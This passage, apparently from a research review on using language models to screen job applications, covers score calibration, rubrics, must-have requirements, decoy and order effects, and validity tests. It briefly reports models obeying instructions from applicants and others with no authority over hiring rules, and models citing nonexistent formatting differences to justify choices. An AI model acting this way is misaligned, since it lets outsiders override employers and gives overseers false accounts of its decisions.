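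However, this way of counting favours fine scales. Any fall in the average score counts, even a tenth of a point, so a model that scored CVs at random would get about half the jobs right, while one that shortlisted everyone would get none right. A result of 14 out of 14 is still far better than chance. The advantage of a 0–100 score over a 1–5 rating is less certain, and with one requirement missing, DeepSeek did better on the 1–5 scale.

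Adding qualifications is an even less fair test of pass-or-fail decisions. When the researchers added three preferred skills to the CVs, GPT-OSS gave higher scores in all 14 jobs but did not shortlist more often in any. The baseline CVs already met every requirement, so the model should already have shortlisted them every time, leaving no room for an increase.

For the checklist, the models labelled each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected the added skills but were much worse at detecting missing requirements, with rates from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). Yet the average score MiniMax gave fell in 13 of the 14 jobs when three requirements were missing, so it could lower a CV's score without correctly listing what the CV lacked.

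Some of the change in the scores could be a response to the amount of text. Removing evidence shortens a CV and adding it lengthens it, and the researchers did not include versions that lost or gained an irrelevant sentence. A model may also infer a missing skill from the rest of the CV, since someone with three years of backend work has probably used SQL. That is a sensible guess about the person, but the wrong answer if the employer asked what evidence the CV contains.

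### A lower score and the same decision

MiniMax gave the software engineer's baseline CV an average of 72.0 out of 100. The version without the three required skills averaged 59.5, and the version with three preferred skills averaged 81.2. When the researchers asked for a pass or fail instead, MiniMax shortlisted every version every time.

These answers are consistent if MiniMax's standard for a pass is low. For each model, the researchers looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced its pass-or-fail decisions.

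| Model | Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passes and the share of fails that the cut-off reproduces, and guessing would give 50%. The engineer's 59.5 is still above MiniMax's cut-off of 53. A score of 65 would correspond to a pass from MiniMax or Nemotron and a fail from DeepSeek or GPT-OSS, so an employer who changes models but keeps the old cut-off could interview quite different people.

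These cut-offs show how a model's scores match its own decisions. They are not recommendations, because those decisions can be wrong. MiniMax, for example, shortlisted an engineer with none of the three skills the job description required. The researchers recommend a small pilot on each kind of job before an employer relies on the scores.

The scores also implicitly weight some requirements more than others. Removing SQL from the engineer's CV lowered GPT-OSS's score by 19.6 points, while removing automated testing lowered it by 3.7. DeepSeek and Nemotron scored the CV slightly higher without automated testing. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the three requirements had significantly different effects on the score. If all three are mandatory, a CV that lacks any one of them should fail, however much that requirement affects the score.

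Names made less difference than qualifications. The researchers found no significant gap in scores between surnames from India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other Indian surnames. Nemotron produced 29 significant differences across first names associated with American ethnic groups, and the other three models produced none. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five other models judge identical job applications under different names, using a 1–5 rating, a yes or no, and a ranking. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant racial gap in any format. They still warn against relying on an audit of one format to approve a model for use in another.

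Individual cases in the Indian test looked more alarming. GPT-OSS scored one engineer's CV at 85 under both the name Pooja Nadar and the name Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two requirements, it scored the CV at 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. The researchers chose such cases after seeing the results, and a gap like this could come from chance variation between calls to the model.

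### When the same CV gets a different score

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The audit set the temperature to zero, which should remove this randomness, but sensibly still made 20 calls per CV. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that answers can vary even at zero because of tiny rounding differences in the calculations, changes to the provider's computers and unannounced updates to the model.

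The averages in the audit vary less than the single score an applicant would normally get. If one model's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of 5 points, two single scores would correctly rank the engineer without the three skills lower about 96% of the time, given the 12.5-point drop. Removing only the automated testing lowered MiniMax's score by 1.7 points, and with the same standard deviation, single scores would rank those two CVs correctly only about 60% of the time. Averages of 20 calls would raise that to about 86%.

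Averaging a model's ratings reduces random variation but does not correct a model that is consistently too harsh or too generous. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had a model rate research papers and counted a rating of 6 or more as a pass. Agreement with the reference verdicts was almost no better than chance, at 0.046 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging more ratings never raised it above 0.052. Moving the cut-off so that the right proportion of papers passed raised agreement to 0.288 with only one rating per paper.

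*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that 12 models grading Brazilian school essays differed greatly in harshness. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although they all correlated similarly with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). A correlation depends on which essays score higher than others, so it doesn't show whether a model is harsh. Correcting the models' marks for their difference from human marks on a sample of essays reduced the worst rate of wrongful fails from 56% to 10%, but didn't resolve the models' disagreements about particular essays.

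An employer could calibrate CV scores in the same way. If its recruiters agree on scores for 50 past CVs, and the model scores those CVs 12 points higher on average, the employer can raise a cut-off of 60 to 72. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough for most of the possible improvement, though calibrating CV scores may take more examples. The employer should also keep some of these CVs to score again later. New model versions shifted the essay marks by up to 133 points, and regrading 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

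### Writing a rubric that a model can apply

Calibration adjusts the final score. To control how the model arrives at that score, the employer can also write a rubric that describes each level of performance. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey research on rubrics for language models and argue that each criterion should be explicit and possible to check separately. They also cite a test in which carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

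The criteria have to come from the job. For the payroll post, the employer could include experience of running a payroll and knowledge of pension rules, but should leave out "professional presence" unless it can explain how that affects the work. Each level then needs to describe something the CV either contains or doesn't.

| Level | Vague description | Observable description |
| --- | --- | --- |
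| 0 | Poor payroll experience | No payroll work listed |
| 1 | Some payroll experience | Less than two years of payroll work |
| 2 | Good payroll experience | At least two years of assisting with a payroll |
| 3 | Excellent payroll experience | At least two years in charge of a monthly payroll |

Dana Whitlock, the invented applicant from earlier, was a payroll assistant from 2021 to 2025. Her experience could be "good" or "excellent" under the vague descriptions, but it is clearly level 2 under the observable ones.

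The prompt should also require the model to quote the part of the CV that supports each level. If the model puts Dana at level 3 and quotes "Payroll assistant, Harlow Foods, 2021–2025", a recruiter can see at once that the line doesn't support that level.

A simple "yes" can hide how weak the evidence is. In *CreateScore*, an unrelated study of 200 synthetic CVs for one data science job, Rupsa Roy (2026) had a model label each criterion a hit, inferred or a miss. Hits and inferences earned the same points. Of the 79 CVs that got credit for experience with cloud computing, 60 got it by inference. An employer might reasonably accept some of these inferences, but it needs to know which credits were inferred. Even with the same rubric, a small model and a much larger one gave the same total to only 20 of 61 applicants.

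Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested some of these measures separately. Their system turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, makes the model cite evidence for its answers, and adjusts the results to match 200 human-scored examples. When GPT-4o mini marked student essays with this system, its agreement with human markers was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Removing the fixed checklist or the cited evidence lowered this to 0.68, and removing the last part of the adjustment lowered it to 0.66. These differences are within the margin of error, but each removal also lowered agreement on the three other tasks, which included judging summaries. Given the original rubric instead, the model reached 0.46 on the essays, or 0.54 with the adjustment, so the adjustment alone explains only about a third of the improvement.

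Scoring all the criteria in one reply can also let a general impression of the applicant affect the level given for each criterion. In Sunkavalli's essay study, asking for each criterion in a separate call halved this effect. Doing the same for CVs would multiply the number of calls, so an employer might use separate calls only for applicants close to the cut-off.

Even with a rubric, a CV's presentation may affect its score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had small open models (up to 8 billion parameters) score CVs one at a time against a rubric for each occupation. They then rewrote the CVs without changing the evidence, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. This changed the result of 29% to 46% of the comparisons between two applicants' scores. Those figures include changes from a win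 to a tie, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so not every change was a mistake. Larger models may be less sensitive to presentation.

### Keeping must-have conditions out of the total

A weighted total lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is reasonable for most criteria but not for a legal requirement. Suppose a hospital needs a nurse with a current licence, and interviews everyone who scores at least 70.

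| Criterion | Maximum | Ellery | Moreau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursing licence | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Years on a ward | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Clinical skills | 30 | 28 | 18 |
| Further training | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 66 |

Ellery, who has no licence to do the job, gets an interview, while Moreau, who has one, is rejected. The model applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric adds the scores together, so points for other criteria can make up for a missing licence.

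Raising the weight of the licence is a poor solution. An applicant without it can score up to 100 minus its weight, so with a cut-off of 70, the licence would have to be worth more than 30 points to rule that applicant out. Two must-have conditions would take up more than 60 points. Three would take up more than 90, leaving fewer than 10 for comparing qualified applicants, and four would need more than the 100 available.

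A simpler approach is to check the licence separately and use the total only for licensed applicants. Moreau would then compete with other licensed nurses on the remaining 75 points, with a new cut-off for that scale. Chen and colleagues note that plain weighted sums ignore such prerequisites and can give applicants credit they shouldn't get. The ranking prompt in *ConFit v3* has a similar problem, since even a missing physician's licence only weakens the match instead of ruling the applicant out.

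Separating the condition helps only if the check is accurate. If the hospital relied on a model that caught 26% of missing requirements, as MiniMax did, about three in four unlicensed applicants would get through. It would be much safer to ask about the licence on the application form and then check the official register. The hospital also has to decide how to treat applicants who don't mention a licence, since they may have forgotten to, and it has to decide who can make exceptions. The second study in *Can AI Judge You?* found that, without safeguards, models often obeyed instructions from people, including applicants, who had no authority to change the hiring rules.

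### Two rubrics in use

AutoScreen-FW, the Japanese graduate-recruitment system by Xu and colleagues, combines its expert role with criteria and sample CVs. Its criteria are fairly concrete. For example, applicants should support their achievements with numbers and focus on a single strength when promoting themselves. But the model must score content, structure and language from 0 to 10 with no definition of the levels. It must then rate the CV as high or low quality "without relying on any fixed formula or threshold". This may help explain why the three models that supplied the reference verdicts disagreed so often.

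The researchers tested the effect of the sample CVs. The table shows how often two small models agreed with each reference model, with and without the samples.

| Reference model | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% → 67.5% | 57.2% → 61.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.5% → 86.8% | 79.3% → 84.9% |
| o3 | 67.4% → 72.2% | 62.8% → 63.3% |

Agreement improved every time, but Xu and colleagues tried many ways of choosing and labelling the samples and reported only the best result for each model. The smallest gains could be due to that selection alone. The same reference model also labelled the samples and decided which answers were correct, so the samples may lead a model to copy the reference model's tendencies. Every run included both the role and the criteria, so the tests can't separate their effects.

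A review at Purdue University followed more of the advice on rubrics. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how the university handled about 3,000 applications to a summer research programme. Staff first applied the eligibility rules, such as a minimum grade average, which left about 1,200 applicants. GPT-5.2 then scored each applicant's personal statement from 0 to 3 on six criteria, with quotations to support each score. A coordinator read the results alongside the statements and drew up the shortlist in about four hours.

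The university's 2024 rubric, written for human markers, gave the top mark for motivation to applicants who showed "contagious enthusiasm". The new rubric defines most levels by what the statement mentions, so an applicant who explains both an interest in science and a reason for continuing in it gets at least 2. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the model did substantially better when levels were described in observable terms, and that the coordinator found the quotations the most useful feature.

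They give no figures for either improvement and made no formal comparison with human scores. They also adjusted the prompt until the model matched the coordinator's scores on about nine sample statements, but didn't test it on other statements. On an 18-point scale, GPT-5.2 and two other OpenAI models usually gave the same strong applicant totals within about 2 points of each other, but their totals for a weak applicant differed by 4 or more. Some of the agreement about strong applicants may only be because high scores can't go much higher.

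### When the criterion is wrong

A clear rubric can also make an unfair criterion easier to apply. To get a 3, the top mark for learning from experience, Purdue's applicants now have to describe "a prolonged personal challenge due to societal issues". The 2024 version also gave a 3 to applicants who described difficulty as a chance to grow. The current rule excludes someone who learned a great deal from a failed experiment, and someone who would rather not discuss a painful experience with a university.

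The criterion for initiative changed in a similar way. The old rubric allowed for differences between colleges, so a personal project with a member of staff could count as top-level initiative at a small one. The new rubric reserves the top mark for students who look for opportunities outside their institution. This is easier to check in a statement, but it may favour students who can afford to travel or who have heard about such opportunities.

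A model could apply both rules perfectly to all 1,200 statements, quote the right sentence every time and give the same marks on every repeat without revealing a flaw in the rubric. Calibration would not reveal the flaw either if the human markers used the same rubric. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own system keeps any errors or gaps in the rubric it starts from.

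## Choosing between candidates: the effects of order and of a decoy

When a model scores each CV in a separate request, an applicant's score can't depend on who else applied. If the employer instead shows the model several CVs at once and asks it to choose, the input also includes the other CVs and the order they appear in. Either can change which applicant the model chooses, even if the applicants' qualifications stay the same.

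### Adding a weaker third candidate

In the main hiring experiment on these effects, Kremena Valkanova and Pencho Yordanov told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an "experienced and fair recruiter" and choose one person for a job (*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, 2024). For a nursing post, the prompt listed two skills, described as equally important, and each candidate's years of experience.

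| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target and the competitor mirror each other, so a recruiter who values both skills equally has no reason to prefer either. The decoy has a year less than the target in both skills, so nobody should hire the decoy while the target is available, but it still beats the competitor on patient care. People tend to choose the target more often when such a decoy is included. Marketing researchers described this decoy effect in shoppers in 1982, and a 1996 experiment found it in people choosing between job candidates. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already tested language models for the decoy effect, using consumer products.

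Valkanova and Yordanov measured the effect as a change in probability:

effect = P(target chosen, with the decoy) − P(target chosen, without the decoy)

Suppose a model chooses the target 50% of the time from two candidates. With the decoy added, it chooses the target 62% of the time, the competitor 36% and the decoy 2%. The effect is the change in the target's share, here 12 percentage points. The test is demanding because a new option normally takes choices from the existing ones. If the three shares were 47%, 38% and 15%, the decoy would have put the target ahead of the competitor, but the measured effect would be −3 points.

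With GPT-3.5, the decoy made the target more likely to win in all six jobs, which ranged from welder to social psychologist. With GPT-4, it did so in five, and the effect was larger on average. The exception was mechanical engineer, where an effect appeared once the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target. A third candidate who was worse than the competitor on both skills helped the competitor, while one who was worse than both candidates made little difference. The decoy's effect was therefore probably not just confusion from having a third option.

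The experiment was much simpler than real hiring, since each candidate was a line of text with two qualifications and a real CV would give the model much more to compare. Even without a decoy, the models often strongly favoured one of the two candidates, although the prompt described the skills as equally important. The order in which each candidate's skills were listed might explain some of this preference, because the researchers did not vary it.

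### Warning the model, and rewording the role

Valkanova and Yordanov then added a long warning to the prompt. It explained the decoy effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore anyone who was worse than another candidate on every qualification. On average, the warning did not significantly reduce the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for the other jobs.

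The models had little chance to follow this advice, because the prompt let them answer only with the chosen candidate's letter. A model that first wrote out its comparisons might have done better, but the researchers did not test this. The experiment covered only six jobs, so it could also have missed a modest improvement.

They also tried four versions of the role instruction, from "You are an expert recruiter" to a paragraph about fairness and precision. The size of the decoy effect did not differ significantly between them, so asking the model to be fair is not a reliable protection against a decoy. All four versions told the model it was a recruiter, so the comparison does not show whether the role itself contributes to the effect.

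### Do newer models have the same problem?

Nobody appears to have repeated the hiring experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (Goel, 2026), which found a decoy effect in GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model.

Research on investment choices suggests that irrelevant options still affect language models' decisions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested how well open and commercial models followed six rules of rational choice when choosing investment portfolios. The models did worst on the rule that adding an irrelevant option should not change the choice between the others.

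*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested the same rule on a model that sorts text into categories, such as types of bank enquiry. According to *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which repeated the test on an open model and also found violations, every added category changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival. A category that resembled the rival drew choices away from it, whereas the decoy nurse helped the candidate she resembled. This may be because a similar category can be as good an answer as the original, so the two split the choices, while a decoy is plainly worse than the candidate it resembles. These studies make it plausible that current models are still sensitive to a third candidate, but they can't show by how much or in whose favour.

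A decoy can arise by accident when someone applies twice and the old CV is a weaker copy of the new one. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could also create a decoy deliberately, by sending a fake, inferior CV alongside the real one. An employer can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before the model compares candidates, though a fake under another name would be harder to catch.

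### Which CV comes first

Order can matter even with only two candidates. Rozado (2026) ran the largest test of this in hiring, published in PeerJ Computer Science as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Each of 22 models received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to choose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The test covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

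The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured whoever came first. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, so the gap between first and second place (27 percentage points) was about twice the gap between women and men. Since each name appeared once in each position, the order effect could not have created the gender gap.

When Rozado asked models to score each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher, and the difference was not significant in any individual model. A very small preference can decide a forced choice, while on a ten-point scale both candidates might get an 8. The CVs were synthetic and closely matched, so names and order could decide the result more easily than in a typical pool of applicants.

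In a later report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) tested ethnicity and again found that most models preferred the first candidate when being chosen was a good outcome. But *Can AI Judge You?* audited four models, and all four chose the stronger of two CVs significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often.

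When the stronger CV came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. Because the models could also declare a tie, this result does not support the paper's conclusion that the weaker CV was then more likely to win. For example, they might have chosen the stronger CV 45% of the time, declared a tie 35% of the time and chosen the weaker CV 20% of the time. The order effect would still be a serious problem, since a better applicant could lose a win by appearing first.

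The audit also gave the models sets of four CVs in all 24 possible orders. The strongest CV won more often than any other, but it won most often when listed last and less often the closer it was to the top.

| Study | Task | Position favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rozado | Choose one of two | First, in 21 of 22 models |
| *Can AI Judge You?* | Choose one of two or declare a tie | Second, in all four models |
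| *Can AI Judge You?* | Choose from four | Last |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rank four, with ties allowed | First, slightly |

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, offer one explanation for such disagreements. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare CVs of similar quality for four professions. The models tended to favour the first CV when the CVs were strong and a later one when they were weak, but each model switched at a different level of quality.

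Quality doesn't easily explain the results of *Can AI Judge You?*, though, because CVs in last place also did best in the lists that tested added skills, where every CV met all the job's requirements. The difference may come from the models or the wording of the prompts. Models can differ on the same task. In a shopping experiment in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), coming first raised a product's chances by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered them by 35 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For human shoppers the effect was 4 points, which could be chance. Without testing a model, an employer can't safely assume that it favours the first CV, or correct for the effect of order.

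### Order compared with race and gender

In Yin and colleagues' study, order usually outweighed gender. When GPT-4o mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, almost as often as when both were the same gender (93.6%). The researchers had selected CVs that could each win in at least one order, so these rates are probably much higher than for ordinary applicants.

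Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller effect in five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models ranked sets of four applicants for jobs, loans or urgent medical care. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average, equivalent to moving up one place in about one of every nine rankings. The effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest racial or gender effect.

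That makes order look about twice as important, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm it. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude only that the two are comparable. Both effects were small. The applicants in these sets differed in quality, so the models had a better basis for ranking them than in Rozado's test.

### What averaging over both orders can hide

Researchers often control for order by running every comparison twice, with the CVs swapped, and averaging the results. Tan and colleagues did this in their Singapore study, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Swapping the CVs treats both candidates equally, but the average doesn't show how much the order mattered. Here are three invented models choosing between two payroll applicants, Harris and Mendes.

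| Model | Harris wins when first | Harris wins when second | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference, no order effect | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No preference, strong order effect | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Prefers Harris, strong order effect | 98% | 18% | 58% |

An employer who submits the CVs once, with Harris's on top, would get Harris 95% of the time from the second model. A researcher who saw only the averages would miss this, because the first two models have the same average and both look neutral by that measure.

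The third model shows how an order effect can also hide a preference. It uses figures from *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by other models. Suppose the model picks whoever comes first in 80% of its decisions, regardless of the CVs. In the other 20%, it picks Harris nine times out of ten. Over both orders, Harris wins half of the first group and 90% of the second:

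0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A strong preference for Harris therefore looks mild. The same reasoning can apply to Rozado's results, where the models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. If they always picked the first candidate in 27% of decisions and ignored order in the rest, women won about 59% of the rest, compared with 56.9% overall. Real models' decisions may not divide so neatly into two kinds, but an averaged gap between groups can understate the models' preference.

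Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the result for each order and the share of pairs in which swapping the CVs changed the winner.

### What the remedies cost

Testing a pair of CVs in both orders doubles the number of requests. Covering every order takes six requests for three CVs and 24 for four. With four CVs, four requests are enough to put each CV in each position once, but this does not balance which CVs appear next to each other.

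The employer also needs a rule for when the two orders produce different winners. Yin and colleagues show that treating this as a tie can discard a real preference. In their example, a model scores one option at 5 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. The option listed first then always wins, even though the model slightly prefers the one it scores at 5.1. If the employer raises the temperature setting and repeats the comparison many times, the preferred option wins more often overall. When the researchers tried this with CVs, one CV in a pair was 1.5 times as likely to win as the other.

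This takes many more requests and shows only which CV the model tends to choose, which may not be the better one. If the two candidates are that close, having a human recruiter look at both may be more sensible.

Swapping the order of the CVs does not remove a decoy effect either. Valkanova and Yordanov still found one after averaging their results over all six orders. Showing the model only two CVs at a time keeps the decoy out of the comparison between the target and the competitor. But if the employer then ranks everyone by number of wins, the decoy could still matter, because the target should always beat it, while the competitor might occasionally lose to it on patient care.

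Allowing ties requires no extra requests and lets the model avoid an arbitrary choice. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed them for this reason, arguing that a forced ranking of identical applications would reflect little except their order. Models can decline to pick a winner when two candidates obviously match. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused to choose between two candidates with the same traits listed in a different order, even though the prompt asked for a preference.

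But allowing ties doesn't remove the order effect when the CVs differ. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of identical applications but none of the sets that varied in quality, and the order effect appeared in those varied sets. The models in *Can AI Judge You?* could also declare a tie, and order still had a large effect. When applicants do tie, the employer still has to decide which of them gets the last interview place.

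Scoring each CV in a separate chat removes both effects completely, because the input contains no other CV. For 100 applicants, this takes only 100 requests, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. Asking for ten scores in one reply, as Varshney and Ganuthula did, leaves the other nine CVs and their order in the input.

When a model scores each applicant separately, the scores vary between runs, and several applicants may get the same one. The employer also needs a cut-off that suits the model. An employer could keep most of the benefit of separate scoring by scoring everyone this way and then comparing only the applicants near the cut-off. For eight such applicants, comparing every pair in both orders would take 56 requests, and a recruiter could read the CVs of any pair whose result changed with the order.

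## Can the model pick the better-qualified candidate?

Removing the effects of order and decoys would make a model's choices more consistent, but not necessarily right. To test whether they are right, Castleman and colleagues made pairs of CVs for which they knew either which applicant was better qualified or that the two were equally qualified.

### Two rules and two measures

The test uses two rules. R(a) is the set of applicant a's qualifications that matter for the job, excluding details such as names and unrelated hobbies.

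- If R(a) contains everything in R(b) and something more, the model should choose a.
- If R(a) and R(b) are the same, the model should treat the applicants as equal and abstain.

For the payroll job, an applicant with two years of payroll experience and knowledge of pension rules should beat one who has only the experience. Two applicants who both have only the experience should tie, even if one of them plays chess. Each rule leads to a measure:

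criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chose the stronger applicant ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model abstained ÷ all equal pairs

Suppose an employer tests three invented screeners on ten pairs, five unequal and five equal.

| Screener | Unequal pairs right | Equal pairs right | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
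| Reads the CVs, with some mistakes | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Always abstains | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer CV | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0% |

The last two get a perfect score on one measure without assessing anybody, so the employer needs both figures. (Castleman and colleagues asked for altered CVs within about 10% of the original length, which makes picking the longer one less useful.)

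### How nine models did

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, covering 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales. For each job, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each produced a set of CVs by removing one to three required qualifications from a baseline CV or adding one to three preferred ones, a method that *Can AI Judge You?* later followed. Each equal pair contained a CV and a reworded copy, with names or awards that suggested different races or genders. There were 6,809 pairs in all. The researchers read a sample of 80 and removed four with minor errors.

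The table shows how often each model chose the stronger applicant, averaged over the two sets of CVs. The last column is an estimate from the published error rates.

| Model | One difference | Two | Three | Average | Chose the weaker applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 96% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% | 93% | under 1% |
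| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 95% | 98% | 90% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 93% | 97% | 90% | 2% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 89% | 93% | 84% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 82% | 92% | 76% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 76% | 77% | 73% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% | 67% | 2% |

Most models did well when the applicants differed in three qualifications and much worse when they differed in one. Castleman and colleagues suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs, which would make the one-qualification results the most relevant to real hiring. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better.

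Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest score, which is worse than a coin toss when the candidates differ in only one respect, but nearly all its failures were abstentions. When it did choose, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 80% for the smaller, higher-scoring Llama 3.1 8B. An employer who sends abstentions to a human recruiter would be much safer with the larger model.

Some of the abstentions may not be mistakes. One job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". Seven of eight models abstained when one CV listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education. The test counts this as an error, although a model could reasonably have accepted the second applicant's work experience as equivalent. In another pair, the only difference was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models abstained. Many recruiters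 would also give no credit for that sentence. Experts in *Can AI Judge You?* disagreed with about a fifth of such single edits, so the scores on pairs with one difference partly reflect uncertainty about what counts as a qualification.

### Recognising a tie

How well the models recognised that applicants were equally qualified depended heavily on the job. This table shows how often they abstained when a man and a woman with equal qualifications applied.

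| Model | Software engineer | Nurse practitioner | Wind turbine technician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 82% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 39% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 53% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 28% | 26% |

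GPT-5 made no errors on the engineer pairs, but it picked a winner in about a third of the technician pairs, choosing men and women equally often (17% each). GPT-4o mini chose the woman in 49% of the technician pairs and the man in 33%. The models sometimes wrote that the applicants were equal and then cited "better formatting", even though the formatting was similar. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training models to answer questions decisively makes it hard for them to abstain.

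The models also abstained less when an award or a professional society, rather than a name, indicated race and gender. With these signals, they wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equal pairs and other groups in 24% on average. With names alone, the rates were 10% for White men and 11% or 12% for everyone else. Most of the gap therefore depends on the awards, and these may not be equivalent. A prize from the "European Men's Professional Association" is a stranger thing to find on a CV than one from a Black professionals' association. (An appendix reports that White software engineers did better than Black ones, but its figures are identical to those for women and men, apparently because of a copying error.)

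### Why a perfect score would not be enough

A screener could score 100% on both measures just by counting each applicant's relevant qualifications. Suppose a payroll job requires payroll experience, and the employer would also like knowledge of pension rules and spreadsheet training. Ito has only the payroll experience. Kovac has both of the preferred qualifications but has never worked on a payroll. The screener would choose Kovac, who has two relevant qualifications to Ito's one, even though only Ito meets the requirement.

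This doesn't break either rule, because each applicant has something the other lacks. The rules cover only pairs that can be ranked without weighing one qualification against another. Real applicants usually differ in several ways at once, so who is better depends on the employer's priorities. Castleman and colleagues accept that passing their test is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

They also argue that a model that is valid on pairs can rank a whole pool of applicants consistently, but this doesn't follow from the two rules. For example, one applicant might have experience in payroll and pensions, a second in pensions and tax, and a third in tax and payroll. A model could choose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, leaving no top candidate. It would still pass the test, because the test never compares applicants like these.

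The constructed CVs may also be too clean, since they fit on a page, list each qualification clearly and contain little else. To check this, the researchers took ten real CVs from software engineers on Reddit, added whatever the job required, and then removed or added qualifications as before. The nine models' average fell from 87% on the constructed software engineering CVs to 78%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was unaffected, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 72% to 43%, again because it abstained. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

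The test is useful for comparing models, but they would probably score lower in real hiring, since even the Reddit CVs had been tidied to fit the job. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because there is little reason to trust a model with harder cases if it often chooses the weaker applicant when the answer is this clear. Castleman and colleagues have published their code, so employers can run the test on their own job descriptions.

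### The same qualifications presented differently

A valid screener should also ignore differences in how applicants present the same evidence, but the small models in Chen and Xiao's study often failed to do so. The researchers invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified applicants for each occupation. They then altered every CV in four ways: padding it with repetition, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose as an AI assistant might, and scrambling the layout as software sometimes does when extracting text from a file. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a fact or gained a skill, and 505 of 510 versions passed.

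The researchers compared the applicants' scores in pairs, before and after each alteration, making 1,000 comparisons for each screener.

| Screener | Scored the stronger applicant higher | Result changed with presentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
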